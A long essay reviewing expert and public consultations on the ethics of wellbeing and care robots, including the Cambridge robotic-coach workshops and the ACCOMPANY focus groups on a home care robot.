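# Community participation in the ethics of wellbeing and care robots

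## Wellbeing robots, the concerns experts had listed, and ways of consulting the public

People live with wellbeing robots and care robots mostly in their own homes or in care homes. A wellbeing robot uses social interaction to support someone's mood, mental health habits or need for company, and its maker does not sell it as a medical device. A care robot helps older, ill or disabled people, or those who look after them, with daily tasks, monitoring or company. The categories overlap, since the same robot may chat with someone and ask about their tablets. Formal carers are trained and paid, while informal carers are unpaid relatives and friends.

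Ethicists, roboticists and lawyers have been publishing warnings about wellbeing and care robots for more than twenty years. Researchers began consulting the people who would live or work with the robots more recently. Whether these consultations reveal concerns the experts missed depends on what the experts had already listed and on how researchers consult people.

### Robots in use

ElliQ is probably the closest to a mass-market example. It is a talking tabletop machine that starts conversations itself, whereas a smart speaker waits for a command. It reminds its owner about medication and appointments and suggests wellness activities. According to the Sealy Center on Aging's *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026), older people use it in thousands of American homes. The maker, Intuition Robotics, reports that 95% of participants in its programmes felt less lonely, but without a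 comparison group this is weak evidence by itself. The Center, part of the University of Texas Medical Branch, is recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with ElliQ for about eight weeks.

Stretch 4 is a wheeled care robot that people tend to compare to a coat rack. *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (ABC News, 2026) describes one that a University of New Hampshire laboratory is piloting in the apartment of Brenda and Brian Marquis. Brian, who is 59, has dementia and a traumatic brain injury. Several times a day, the robot rolls out of the hallway, asks whether he wants to exercise, and plays a workout video on its screen if he says yes. It also reminds him to eat lunch and drink water.

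Paro, a robotic seal covered in fur, moves its tail when someone strokes it and can learn to respond to its name. Two Cardiff University researchers report in The Conversation's *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (2026) that West Berkshire Council in England has been trying out robotic pets in its care homes. Companion systems are best at monitoring and prompting. The researchers say that those now on trial in Britain cannot help anyone up after a fall, or wash or dress them.

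Whether a medical regulator examines such a robot depends largely on what its maker says it is for. The US Food and Drug Administration treats low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle as "general wellness" products, and Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) gives stress management as an example of a permitted claim. The agency chooses not to enforce its device rules for physical products of this kind, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*. Paro falls outside this category, and AccessGUDID's *PARO Robot* entry in the US device database describes the seal as a neurological therapeutic device for pain, anxiety, depression and much else. A similar seal marketed only for relaxation could probably be used in the same care home without such an entry.

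### The experts' list

Experts had published most of their concerns by 2012. In *Granny and the robots* (2012), Sharkey and Sharkey set out six concerns about using robots to care for older people. They based their arguments on human rights documents, an existing catalogue of human values and other people's experiments. They collected no data from users but recommended detailed consultation with older people.

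Three later studies were broader in scope. *Gathering Expert Opinions for Social Robots' Ethical, Legal, and Societal Concerns* (Fosch-Villaronga, Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux, 2019) reports on four workshops at robotics events between 2015 and 2017, including meetings in Barcelona, Yokohama and Edinburgh. There were 43 participants, including the three moderators, and the organisers chose them based on the abstracts they submitted. The organisers sorted the discussion into five groups of challenges but did not transcribe it systematically, and they describe the result as a position paper that includes their own views.

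In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) began with a scoping review, a systematic search meant to map a literature without grading it. They screened 734 records from 2006 to 2023, kept 43 papers and copied out 235 passages. They then showed the resulting list to experts in technology ethics and philosophy in two online focus groups. Six of the fourteen experts they invited agreed to take part.

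The largest of the four is *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots*, by Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2026). They searched four databases in early 2023 and analysed 248 publications on social robots in the care of older people. Their scheme has 60 top-level categories, 141 at the next level and 123 below that, divided among hazards, opportunities and questions they call unsettled. They did not appraise the quality of the publications because, they say, there is no agreed method for appraising ethical argument.

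Seven concerns recur in this literature. One of them, loss of human contact, appears in all four studies. *In the Hands of Machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) argued that economic pressure would turn any labour a robot saved into fewer human visits. Sharkey and Sharkey describe how contact could be lost in a single household. A robot that cleans the floor may replace a cleaner who also stops to chat, and a son who can steer a robot round his mother's flat has less reason to drive over. The usual reply is that robots get people talking. In one study that Sharkey and Sharkey cite, care home residents spoke more to each other when Paro was in the room. In another, visits from a robot dog reduced loneliness as much as visits from a real one. But the control group in that study had no visits at all, and Sharkey and Sharkey point out that a prisoner in solitary confinement would benefit from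 a robot too. The dispute is therefore mostly about what the robot replaces, which varies from one home to the next.

Experts disagree more sharply about deception. Robert Sparrow argued in 2002 that people must delude themselves about what a robot pet is to benefit much from it. Sharkey and Sharkey think this is too simple, because a person can know that a robot seal is a machine and still enjoy treating it as alive. This argument is weaker for people with dementia. Leineweber and colleagues leave the question open, since some of the benefits reported for these patients may depend on a degree of deception.

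Infantilisation, the worry that giving adults toy-like robots treats them as children, is usually raised alongside deception. The evidence on it is also mixed. Critics of doll therapy in dementia care find it demeaning, but Sharkey and Sharkey cite research in which older people regarded playing with robots as a grown-up activity. Attachment was added to the list after the six concerns of 2012. Abbo and colleagues define it as emotional dependence on the robot and class it as a threat to the user's autonomy.

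The privacy problem goes beyond data. A mobile robot with a camera can enter a bedroom before the occupant has dressed, and a person with Alzheimer's disease may forget that it is there. At one of the workshops that Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues ran, participants described group therapy sessions in which only some children had parental permission to share images. Leineweber and colleagues record a counterargument that a robot may intrude less than a human carer because it has no personal interest in what it sees.

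Loss of autonomy covers two different fears. One is that a robot will handle people like objects, lifting and moving them without a word. The other is that it will overrule its user for the sake of safety. Sharkey and Sharkey see a slippery slope from a robot that is allowed to turn off a forgotten cooker, to one that restrains someone from climbing on a chair, to what they call "authoritarian robotics". They also consider the opposite case, in which a user orders the robot to throw them off a balcony.

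The last concern is responsibility for harm. If someone in a powered exoskeleton kicks a nurse, it is unclear whether to blame the wearer or the suit. Workshop participants proposed a compensation fund modelled on those for natural disasters. Leineweber and colleagues note a more ordinary risk. If the law makes no designer, vendor or care facility liable, the person receiving care could have to pay for whatever the robot breaks.

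| Concern | Sharkey and Sharkey | Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues | Abbo and colleagues | Leineweber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human contact | One of the six | One of the five groups | "Social substitute" | Social isolation |
| Deception | One of the six | No group of its own | "Tricking" and "identity disclosure" | Hazard, and an unsettled question |
| Infantilisation | Paired with deception | No group of its own | No topic of its own | Part of discrimination |
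| Attachment | Not among the six | No group of its own | Topic under autonomy | Part of deception about bonds |
| Loss of privacy | One of the six | Paired with security | Five topics | Hazard for care recipients and for carers |
| Loss of autonomy | Two of the six: control and liberty | Robots overriding human decisions | "Control", "dependence", "manipulation" | Dependency, and barriers to informed decisions |
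| Responsibility for harm | Paired with who may control the robot | Runs through all five groups | "Accountability" | Hazard, and an unsettled question |

The full list has many more than seven concerns. It includes lost jobs, extra cleaning work for staff, and the fear that a society that hands care to machines will forget how to be compassionate. At the Yokohama workshop, Japanese participants said that older people in Japan did not want carers who spoke poor Japanese, and that robots could fill the gap. The discussion then turned to whether robots might be a polite way of discriminating.

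The list is a flawed baseline because not all of its concerns came from experts. Of the 43 papers that Abbo and colleagues kept, 25 reported an empirical study, often with older people or children. Leineweber and colleagues note that an older person may lose confidence in a carer who uses the robot to watch them. They cite Jenkins and Draper (2015), whose *Care Monitoring and Companionship* drew on interview-style data from older people and carers. A concern may therefore be on the experts' list in 2026 because a member of the public raised it a decade earlier. A fair comparison sets each consultation against what experts had published before it, which for the older consultations is roughly the six concerns of 2012.

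### From surveys to community research

Ways of consulting the public differ in how much control participants have over the wording of the questions, the evidence they see, the conclusions, and sometimes the robot itself.

Survey respondents have little control, because researchers write the questions and usually the permitted answers. But surveys can show how common a view is and how it varies with age or experience, which none of the other methods can do. A Eurobarometer poll from the early 2010s found that 60% of respondents wanted a ban on robots in the care of children, older people and the disabled, while 7% wanted a ban on military robots. This result is striking but hard to use, because it is unclear whether respondents were picturing a lifting arm, a camera or a talking toy. Surveys also rarely pick up concerns their designers did not think of, unless they include a box for free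 comments and someone reads the responses.

A focus group is a moderated discussion among a small group, which researchers record or note and then analyse for recurring views and disagreements. Participants answer in their own words and can drag the conversation somewhere the moderator had not planned. The method is good at finding reasons, and at finding disagreements between people who would have ticked the same box. It cannot say how widespread a view is, and confident speakers can crowd out the rest. It is also weak on anything that only daily use would reveal. The New Hampshire laboratory asked focus groups of older adults in memory care units what sort of home robot they would like, and many chose designs that resembled pets. Stretch, people said, looked like a coat hanger. Momotaz Begum, who runs the project, told ABC News that her team had learned over time that the look does not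 matter. (That is the researcher's verdict, of course, and the focus groups may not share it.)

In some workshops, participants fill in a worksheet before or during the discussion. One example is the ethics canvas, a single page with prompts on six ethical issues. Writing helps quieter people contribute, and the prompts make sure the group covers subjects it might have skipped. But the prompts also shape the answers, because people given a box marked "privacy" will write something in it. Expert studies have the same problem. Abbo and colleagues had their ethicists write on virtual sticky notes before discussing anything, then gave them about twenty minutes to review a ready-made table of values. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues gave participants in two of their four workshops a booklet of three case studies beforehand. Parts of the expert literature rest on an afternoon's work with a few dozen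 people, so public consultations are less flimsy by comparison than they often look.

Co-design gives prospective users a say in what gets built. It is the best of these methods for detecting practical problems, such as a warning that goes off at the wrong moment or a control that people with stiff fingers cannot use. Sharkey and Sharkey admire an example from outside robotics, a smart home for one man with dementia. Its developers kept detailed records of his behaviour and consulted his daughter and care workers at length. The system turned off the cooker if he left it on, but he could override it. If he went near the front door at night, it played a recording of his daughter encouraging him back to bed. His sleep and continence improved. Still, other people did much of the talking during the design process, which is a common difficulty when the user has dementia. Co-design is also poor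 at detecting outright refusal, because someone has usually decided that there will be a robot before the sessions begin, and people who don't want one are unlikely to volunteer.

A citizens' jury can consider whether to have a wellbeing robot. A small group of people, typically chosen to reflect a wider population, hears evidence, questions witnesses, discusses for some days and reaches reasoned conclusions. Juries can show what people think once they know more, and which trade-offs they will accept after hearing the objections. They are too small to measure public opinion, and whoever picks the witnesses strongly influences the outcome. They usually produce recommendations, which a ministry or company is free to ignore.

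Research run by community members involves the public most, since people from the affected group choose the question, gather the material and interpret it. It can reveal that professionals were asking the wrong question, which is very hard to discover in a study the professionals designed. People may also tell a neighbour things they would not tell a university researcher. However, these projects tend to be small and local, and the members who volunteer to lead them do not necessarily represent the rest of the community.

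The ranking is rough, since a jury controls its conclusions but not the engineering, and a co-design group may choose every button without discussing whether the product should exist. Whichever of the six methods is used, it also matters whether participants have lived with a robot or only heard about one. A Japanese care home director told Reuters in 2007 that residents liked a talking robot for about a month and then lost interest. Leineweber and colleagues recommend repeating assessments as people get used to a technology, and the Texas study of ElliQ is based on the same idea. The study's lead researcher, Melissa Morrow, says that if the robot does not fit into someone's life, "that is a finding too".

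### Turning remarks into themes

Except for surveys with fixed answers, these methods produce a lot of spoken and handwritten material, which researchers usually study through thematic analysis. The analyst attaches short labels, called codes, to passages and groups the codes into themes. Abbo and colleagues applied this procedure to published papers in six steps. They copied out the relevant passages, gave each a first code, grouped the codes into candidate themes, compared and debated the results, named the themes, and wrote the report.

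In an invented example, three people are discussing a robot that reminds people to take their tablets. The first says, "My son would know I'd had a bad night before I'd decided to tell him." The second says, "I'd be on my best behaviour in my own kitchen." The third says, "The girl who does my mornings would hate it listening." An analyst might code these remarks as "family finds out first", "performing for the robot" and "carer overheard". All three involve someone changing what they do or say because the robot is present, so the analyst groups them into a theme called "the robot as a witness".

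The name an analyst gives a theme can affect whether it seems new. "Robots alter what families and carers tell each other" makes the group's remarks sound like a discovery. Had the analyst labelled the same remarks "privacy", the group would appear to have repeated something that was on the experts' list in 2012. Claims that a consultation found new themes, or found none, therefore need checking against what people said, where the researchers have published it.

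Abbo and colleagues consulted six ethicists in focus groups about an existing list of topics. The list had 24 topics under 9 values beforehand and 26 under 8 afterwards. The two extra topics were split from existing ones. "Bias" had been part of "exclusion", and "identity disclosure", meaning that the robot makes clear it is a machine, had been part of "transparency". Much of the other change was renaming and regrouping. The ethicists refined the list but added no wholly new concern, so it would be odd to expect a group of pensioners to add one.

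### What counts as an addition

Participants can add to the experts' list in three ways, and each calls for a different check.

They may raise a concern that was absent from it. This is the simplest kind of contribution but the hardest to establish, because almost any concern fits somewhere in a scheme with over three hundred categories. Comparing dates helps to show whether a concern was new. The third remark above, about the carer who would hate the robot listening, matches a hazard listed in the 2026 review by Leineweber and colleagues, the privacy of care providers. The six concerns from 2012 are about the older person and do not include it, so the remark would have been a real addition in a study from 2011.

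Members of the public may also weigh a known concern differently from experts. Experts have written a lot about deception. If people who use robot pets turn out to care little about it and a lot about who pays for repairs, the list of concerns stays the same, but a designer with limited time should probably not start with deception. Participants show how they weigh the concerns when they rank them, trade one against another, or reject one outright. How often a topic came up is weaker evidence, since a moderator can prompt mentions just by asking.

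Participants may also make a known concern concrete. An engineer can't program "privacy" directly, but can program a robot to stay out of the bathroom unless someone calls it. Sometimes experts have already proposed such a detail. Sharkey and Sharkey suggested in 2012 that a monitoring robot should do the equivalent of knocking and wait for an invitation to come in. A participant who asks for a robot that knocks therefore confirms an existing proposal, and adds to it only by going further, for instance by saying what the robot should do when nobody answers.

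## Three community workshops in Cambridge on robotic wellbeing coaches

A robotic wellbeing coach leads someone through a short mental exercise, such as describing two things they feel grateful for, and responds to what they say. In *Who Owns the Robot?*, Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025) asked 22 people at three University of Cambridge events what could go wrong if such coaches became real products. They describe the study as anticipatory ethics, the attempt to identify harms before a technology is widely used. Starting early leaves time to change the design, but it requires participants to imagine most of what they are judging.

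### What the team had already heard

Members of the team had been consulting users for several years. *Robots as Mental Well-being Coaches* (Axelsson, Spitale and Gunes, 2022) combined three earlier studies. In one, first published in 2021, eight people who had tried wellbeing exercises and three professional coaches discussed an imaginary robot. In another, 20 Cambridge students did exercises with Pepper, a humanoid robot with a tablet on its chest, and then gave interviews. In the third, three of those students later joined two coaches to discuss the robot and edit a script for it.

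Privacy was the main ethical worry throughout. One participant asked who would store and be able to read the data in a country with an authoritarian government. A mindfulness coach wanted the robot to adapt to each person without collecting anything about them. The researchers explained why it could not do both, but not everyone was convinced. Two other coaches thought a robot might keep information more private than they did, since human coaches sometimes have to pass information on or reveal it by accident.

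The 2022 paper ends with seven recommendations, three of them ethical. A human should check that a prospective user is not in a mental health crisis. Users should give informed consent to data collection. Researchers should explain what the robot can and cannot do, in language that suits the person. None of the seven is about employers, although participants had mentioned the workplace as a convenient place to use the robot during a break.

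### The participants

Six of the 22 people in the 2025 study were visitors to a science festival. Each chose between QTrobot, a childlike machine 90 cm tall with a torso and arms, and Misty II, a toylike robot 36 cm tall that moves on treads. The robot led a brief exercise. The visitor then filled in a worksheet called the ethics canvas and talked to a researcher for about ten minutes. The researchers did not ask for ages, genders or occupations, because the department's ethics committee had advised them to protect the visitors' privacy.

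Another twelve were attending a conference for women in computer science, aimed mainly at people early in their careers. They watched a video of someone doing a similar exercise with QTrobot, filled in their canvases and talked as a group for about 40 minutes. Ten gave at least some personal details. Nine had a background in computer science, and two worked with social robots frequently.

The last four belonged to a special interest group in the history and philosophy of science. Two were in philosophy, one in medical sociology and one in anthropology, and none had much experience of social robots. They watched the same video and had a discussion of the same length.

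### The ethics canvas

Axelsson, Oliveira and colleagues created the canvas before the study, presenting it in *Social Robot Co-Design Canvases* (2022) as one of ten worksheets for teams in which engineers design a robot with its future users and other specialists. They refined the set in seven workshops with 97 people and tried it out on a robot that guides library visitors to books and on one that plays online games with teenagers. According to *Ethical Considerations When Constructing Participatory Design Protocols for Social Robots* (2022), the canvas begins with prompts about six problems a robot might contribute to, followed by prompts for solutions.

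| Prompt | Why it is on the canvas | What the gaming robot's designers decided |
|---|---|---|
| Physical safety | Machinery can crush or pinch | A human should watch for overheating motors |
| Data security | People may reveal more to a sociable robot than to a computer | Check the application against EU data protection law |
| Transparency | Users who overestimate a robot may rely on it too much | Be honest about who is controlling the robot |
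| Equality across users | A robot's looks and training data can carry stereotypes | Make the robot gender-neutral |
| Emotional consideration | People tend to treat robots as if they were alive | Be equally rude to everyone, but not hurtful |
| Behaviour enforcement | Mistreating a robot may harden people towards each other | Users should not copy the robot's rudeness |

The designers deliberately made the robot rude, modelling its character on aggressive online gamers. No teenagers took part in the design workshops. After a six-hour trial, one teenager said the robot was too rude and had made them anxious, and the team decided to make it friendlier. The designers had noted this risk beforehand but still misjudged how much rudeness a 14-year-old would enjoy.

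In the Cambridge workshops, each participant filled in a canvas individually. Some answers, such as "Yes, because that affection won't be returned", read like replies to a printed question, so they do not show that participants would have raised attachment unprompted.

Two of the researchers then carried out a thematic analysis of the written answers, using their notes from the discussions to help. They found four themes and phrased each as a question because they thought none of the issues had a simple solution.

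### Is it safe, and how can we know?

Participants worried more about emotional harm than physical injury. One conference attendee imagined the robot falling off a table, and a festival visitor wrote "getting attacked by the robot". Another visitor pictured someone with a temper lashing out at the robot. But most of the discussion was about what happens when people grow fond of a coach or confide in it.

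Festival visitors feared that users would trust the robot too much and reveal too much about themselves. They also thought it should never stand in for parents who are away for long periods. Someone in the philosophy of science group thought it would be disappointing to have to explain who you are again to a robot that has already supported you. A festival visitor wanted the robot's memory wiped after each session, which would make that repetition unavoidable. The team had met the same conflict in 2022, when people asked for both personal attention and privacy. This time nobody had to resolve it, because the two people were at different events.

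Participants disagreed about whether attachment was harmful. One conference attendee wrote that patients need to become attached to a therapist, "otherwise no cure", while another thought people attached to robots might forget what a human bond is like.

To establish that a robot is safe, participants suggested testing it on a wide range of people and publishing code that outsiders can verify. One festival visitor proposed taking robots out of service for a month or so to test whether they had learned bad behaviour. Axelsson and colleagues add that ISO 13482, the international standard for personal care robots, does not appear to address psychological or emotional safety.

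None of these concerns was new in 2025. The printed canvas already listed physical safety and emotional effects, and attachment was among the topics that Abbo and colleagues published that January. Participants' greater concern for emotional harm is little evidence of how they differ from experts, since a talking robot on a tabletop poses few physical dangers. Participants did add detail, such as the month off, which is specific enough to go into a maintenance schedule, although a user who had grown attached to the robot would presumably miss it.

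### Who is it built for and with?

A festival visitor asked, "Why are the robots always white?" and wondered whether designers had based the eyes on Western norms too. Someone in the philosophy of science group asked whether the voice was gendered or racialised. A conference attendee expected the robot to give inappropriate advice to people from other cultures, and suggested training it on data from many cultures. Festival visitors mentioned people with hearing problems, and thought neurodivergent users might need robots of different shapes.

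A conference attendee wrote that a robot meant to appeal to everyone needs dialogue relevant to everyone; otherwise, "it can only talk about yoga and green juice". The attendee also noted that the robot's price affects who gets help.

In the philosophy of science group, someone pointed out that a person already living with bullying could experience it again from the robot. The concern is plausible because these robots often interrupt, mishear or fail to reply. Axelsson and colleagues cite research in which socially anxious people read other people's reactions to them more negatively, and suspect that such errors could be especially hard on an anxious user.

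The researchers are less convincing about engineers. One festival visitor, an engineer, thought cuteness should not be a primary concern, while two other visitors said it helped them relate to the robot. The researchers connect this to a wider problem of engineers building cold, unrelatable machines. They cite other literature on engineering culture, but one visitor's opinion of a robot's face adds very little to it.

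Ostrowski, Walker and colleagues had already published this question in *Ethics, Equity, & Justice in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), as part of a set for robot designers. According to Zhu, Wen and Williams (2024), Ostrowski and colleagues adapted the questions from Sasha Costanza-Chock's work on design justice, which is about who takes part in design and who benefits from it, and added six more. The list, reproduced in *Table 16 HRI Equitable Design (Ostrowski et al. 2022)* (2025), includes "Who do we design for, or with?" and questions about who is missing from the target users and whose preferences count. The Cambridge workshops confirmed that people outside robotics, at least those who attend university events, care about these things too.

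Their contribution was again in the detail. The remark about green juice lets someone writing a robot's dialogue check whether an exercise would make sense to a person who can't afford yoga classes. That is easier to act on than the advice to "include diverse users."

### Who owns the robot and the data?

Many of the participants' written comments about data raised familiar issues. They expected people to tell a wellbeing coach private stories and details about their health. One festival visitor asked how the data would be physically stored, and another wondered how data protection law would apply to a machine that interacts "like it was human". A conference attendee thought only the people involved should be able to see the information.

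One of the four scholars of the history and philosophy of science wrote on the canvas, "Question of who owns the robots - employer? or potentially only your health care". In the group's discussion, participants said they would not use a wellbeing robot if their employer had access to the data, and that a robot provided by an employer would feel like surveillance. They also imagined an employer requiring staff to use one in pursuit of a "gold standard" in employee wellbeing. Staff would then have to "perform a type of wellness", and the robot would be a "type of silencing strategy".

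Axelsson and colleagues don't explain the last phrase further, but the group may have meant something like this. Suppose a team is two people short and everyone is exhausted. Someone complains, and the manager replies that there is a wellbeing robot on the third floor. The complaint was about staffing, but the company has treated it as a problem with the employee's state of mind. If attendance is compulsory and the results might reach the manager, the employee also has a good reason to tell the robot that everything is fine, which leaves the company with a record of contented staff.

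Better data protection would solve only part of this. Deleting every recording would stop the employer from listening in, but it would not help someone who has to attend the sessions, or whose complaints about workload keep ending in a referral to the third floor. The researchers' interpretation of "robot ownership" therefore looks doubtful. They treat the phrase as shorthand for data ownership, and as a sign that people do not understand how robots collect data and share it with other companies' software. Some participants may have been unclear about that, but someone who worries about having to perform wellness has understood that whoever provides the robot can set the conditions for using it.

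Participants suggested that they might feel differently about a robot owned by a healthcare provider. The researchers attributed this to trust in the existing protections for health care, though how far the law covers a wellbeing robot is a separate question.

*Appropriateness of LLM-equipped Robotic Well-being Coach Language in the Workplace* (Spitale, Axelsson and Gunes, 2024) reports on a robotic coach placed in the offices of Cambridge Consultants, where 17 employees had a session of about ten minutes a week for four weeks. The robot used an OpenAI language model to converse. The complaints in the published findings are about how it talked. It asked for practical details when people expected it to ask about their feelings, and it gave them 30 seconds to think of an example. When one woman described a presentation she had given, the robot misheard her and credited "Dave".

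None of the reported complaints is about the employer seeing the data. This is weak evidence against the scholars' fears, because the follow-up focus group was about language, and the employees had volunteered for a university study with the university's own consent forms. A company that bought its own robot and told staff to use it would be a different case. One employee said a session felt like a "job interview". Another felt under "pressure" when the robot kept asking how often he practised the guitar, because he had not practised much. Both seem to have felt that the robot was assessing them, though they did not blame the company.

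Ostrowski and colleagues had also published the question in the study's title. "Who owns the robot?" appears word for word in *Table 16 HRI Equitable Design (Ostrowski et al. 2022)*, under the heading of autonomy. Privacy at work was not a new concern either, since researchers had written about wellbeing applications with sensors in homes and workplaces by 2012. Compulsory wellness and the use of robots to silence complaints are harder to find in earlier work on robot ethics. Abbo and colleagues reviewed robots in healthcare, education and private homes, and the 2026 review by Leineweber and colleagues dealt with the care of older people, so neither team had much reason to look at offices. Experts on workplace wellness schemes may have known about both problems for years, but the two are still the study's strongest additions to the roboticists' and ethicists' lists.

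Ownership also mattered more to participants than a list of their concerns would suggest. They said they would refuse to use the robot over it, and a designer couldn't resolve that objection by giving the robot a friendlier voice.

A follow-up study could test this by offering people the same robot but telling some that their employer provides it and others that a clinic does. *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025) examines three other influences on how private a coach feels: how openly it provides information, how much control the user has, and how far it acts without prompting.

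### Why a robot?

The philosophy of science group was also the most sceptical about whether anyone needs a robotic coach. One member worried that once a robot exists, people will assume that someone ought to use it. A conference attendee wrote, "Not every user likes robots!"

Festival visitors, who had met the robots, tended to talk about how the robots looked. One liked Misty's "really cute face". Another avoided QTrobot because it seemed more masculine and "looked down on me". A third chose QTrobot because it was more humanoid and they could chat with it "like a therapist". This last remark should probably worry the designers, since the team has said since 2022 that a coach must not replace a therapist.

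One visitor suggested making robots deliberately unlike humans. A member of the philosophy of science group pointed out that problems such as misplaced attachment may grow as a robot becomes more like a person, but the robot may have to be somewhat like a person to do any good. Ethicists have had the same argument about robot pets and deception for two decades.

Participants also wanted clear information about the robots. A conference attendee blamed *Transformers*, *Big Hero 6* and *Wall-E* for unrealistic ideas of what a robot can feel or provide. Someone in the philosophy of science group asked for an explanation of what the robot is, how it works, what it cannot offer and what the risks are. Another member wanted to know how its makers had and had not trained it. Axelsson and colleagues point out that researchers usually think of transparency as released code or technical descriptions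 of a model, which would not have satisfied these participants.

The researchers themselves add that a robot should not do therapy that involves trauma unless a human professional supervises it, and that people who do not want a robot should be able to decline without losing access to mental health services. The right to decline matters most in the office, where employees may face consequences for refusing.

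The question "Why a robot?" is an old one. Sparrow and Sparrow asked in 2006 whether robots should look after older people at all. The "problem space" worksheet in *Social Robot Co-Design Canvases* asks design teams what advantages a robot would have over a human or another device, partly to discourage projects where a robot has no particular benefit. The scholars' worry arises later, once the robot is in the building and someone has to justify the expense. Participants were most useful on transparency, where their requests form a rough outline for a user guide.

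### What the canvas left out

Two participants wrote criticisms of the canvas on the canvas itself. A conference attendee listed "Office environment robot usage" as missing, and a member of the philosophy of science group wrote "Internal ethics, larger context considerations, ethics of new technology". Axelsson and colleagues acknowledge that the six prompts steered the conversation and do not directly address how a robot fits into an organisation. They say these criticisms led them to widen their analysis from the six issues to the four questions.

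This is the clearest effect participants had in the study, though it changed only a research framework and not any robot. The researchers do not report going back to ask participants whether the four questions were the right ones.

The gap arose partly because the workshops used only one of the set's ten worksheets. Another, the "service ecosystem" canvas, is for drawing arrows between the robot, its users and other stakeholders to show who gets data, money or value from whom. Participants could easily add an employer to it. The designers had added this sheet after roboticists asked for more help in thinking about a robot's surroundings, so engineers had noticed much the same gap years before. Anyone repeating the workshops could hand out both sheets, although visitors to a science festival might not have the patience for a second one.

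### Documentation, a robot that answers, and power

Axelsson and colleagues want developers to document their answers to the four questions before deploying a robot. Users should have easy access to this documentation before and during sessions. The researchers also adopted participants' suggestion that the robot should answer questions about itself. In the simplest version, a user could ask "Who can hear this?" and the robot would reply from a stored list of frequently asked questions.

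This would work reasonably well for safety tests and training data, where the manufacturer knows the answers. Ownership is harder, because the manufacturer doesn't know who will buy the robot. A hospital and an insurance company could buy the same model, and the true answer to "Who can hear this?" would be different for each. Each buyer would have to write this part of the robot's answers and keep it up to date. The user would also rely on the owner's robot for information about the owner. The researchers call for more regulation in general but do not suggest who should check the robot's answers.

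They also rewrite the four questions in terms of power, as an example of how others might extend them. The question about safety becomes whether the robot has the power to affect my wellbeing, keep me safe or hurt me. The question about who the robot is built for and with becomes who has the power to decide how it is designed and how it behaves, including behaviour that may influence me. The question about ownership now covers both the "means of data production" (the hardware, the software and any linked systems) and whose interests the data serves. "Why a robot?" becomes whether using it is in my interest, and whom I empower by doing so.

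The rewritten version of "Why a robot?" works better for the robot on the third floor. An employer could answer the original by listing benefits to staff. Asking whom the sessions empower also raises what the company gains from them, such as the "gold standard". But the researchers wrote this version themselves, so it does not count as a participant contribution, and they leave the answers to future work.

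### How far the evidence goes

The researchers say they chose the three events to meet people who were interested in robotics but under-represented in its development. Women are scarce in the field, which was a good reason to invite them, but the views of nine computer scientists are a poor guide to the concerns of people without technical training. Their advice to give a robot more diverse data is roughly what one would expect from computer scientists. The six festival visitors came closest to the general public, though at least one was an engineer.

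All three events took place at one university, and none of the groups consisted of people who were about to receive a wellbeing robot. Axelsson and colleagues define a community loosely, as people who share an interest but need not live near each other. They recommend that future studies work with local communities and with people whom existing services neglect, and they suggest borrowing from citizens' assemblies.

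The format also differed between groups. Festival visitors tried a robot and then spoke to a researcher one-to-one, while everyone else watched a video and talked as a group. The scholars may have been the most critical because of their training or because they hadn't tried a robot themselves, and these explanations can't be separated in this study.

The researchers did not record the conversations because they wanted people to speak freely without feeling observed, which is reasonable in a study about a machine that listens. But the discussion of employers, the most original part of the study, is documented only by a line on a canvas and some phrases in the researchers' account. Readers cannot tell how many of the four scholars agreed, or whether a researcher mentioned offices first. The written remarks have problems too, as the main text credits a comment about treating everyone as "white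 western users" to the philosophy of science group, while the appendix credits it to someone at the computing conference.

The researchers consider 22 people enough because they had answered their research question and observed saturation, the point at which further data brings no new information. They do not show how they established saturation, and they write that their list is "by no means exhaustive". Saturation depends on who takes part and what the researchers ask them. *Robots as Mental Well-being Coaches* also claimed saturation in 2022, after three studies in which the workplace came up as a pleasant place for a break with a robot, but the fear of having to appear well for an employer came up three years later, in a conversation among four people.

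## Twenty-one focus groups on a home care robot in Britain, France and the Netherlands

It is easier to tell whether participants have added anything when the experts write down their own list of values before the discussions. This was the order in ACCOMPANY, a European research project on robot companions for older people that ran from October 2011 to September 2014. First, two ethicists, Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, proposed six values that a home care robot should respect, and ranked autonomy above the rest. The project team then discussed four invented cases with 123 people, without showing them the list. Finally, the two ethicists considered whether the six values needed revising.

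The robot was Care-O-bot 3, a mobile machine with an arm and a tablet, which researchers also tried out in German care homes. In ACCOMPANY, it was meant to work in a home fitted with sensors, where it would fetch things, give reminders, learn its owner's routine and detect falls. The intended user lived alone and could make their own decisions, but was becoming frail and a little forgetful.

### Six values, with autonomy on top

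Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, drew the values from the existing literature and from the purposes of the robot. They define them roughly as follows:

- Autonomy is being able to set goals in life and choose the means.
- Independence is being able to carry out those goals without other people's permission, help or resources.
- Enablement is having the means to achieve one's goals. In the later papers it is the process of gaining or regaining abilities that daily life requires, as in physiotherapy.
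- Safety is being able to avoid pain or harm without difficulty.
- Privacy is being able to pursue one's goals unobserved.
- Social connectedness is regular contact with friends and loved ones, plus safe access to strangers one chooses to meet.

Autonomy and independence are easy to confuse. Someone who freely chooses to be a sailor makes an autonomous choice but still depends on a shipping company to hire them. Many older people likewise know what they want but need physical help to get it.

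The argument for putting autonomy first is that an older adult is still an adult. People generally let a middle-aged man choose bad company or ignore his doctor, even if he relies on his daughter for housework. A 45-year-old does not lose this freedom by being forgetful or having stiff knees, so an 80-year-old should not lose it either. Sorell and Draper make an exception for threats to life and for major harm, but they set the threshold high because almost any choice carries some risk. The robot should let someone get up if they would rather risk a week of bruises than stay in a chair.

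### Who took part

*Ethical Dimensions of Human-Robot Interactions in the Care of Older People* (Draper, Sorell and colleagues, 2014) reports that each group consisted of older people aged 62 to 95, informal carers or formal carers.

| | France | Netherlands | UK | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | 3 groups, 19 people | 2 groups, 10 people | 4 groups, 26 people | 9 groups, 55 people |
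| Informal carers | 3 groups, 15 people | 2 groups, 11 people | 1 group, 4 people | 6 groups, 30 people |
| Formal carers | 3 groups, 18 people | 2 groups, 14 people | 1 group, 6 people | 6 groups, 38 people |

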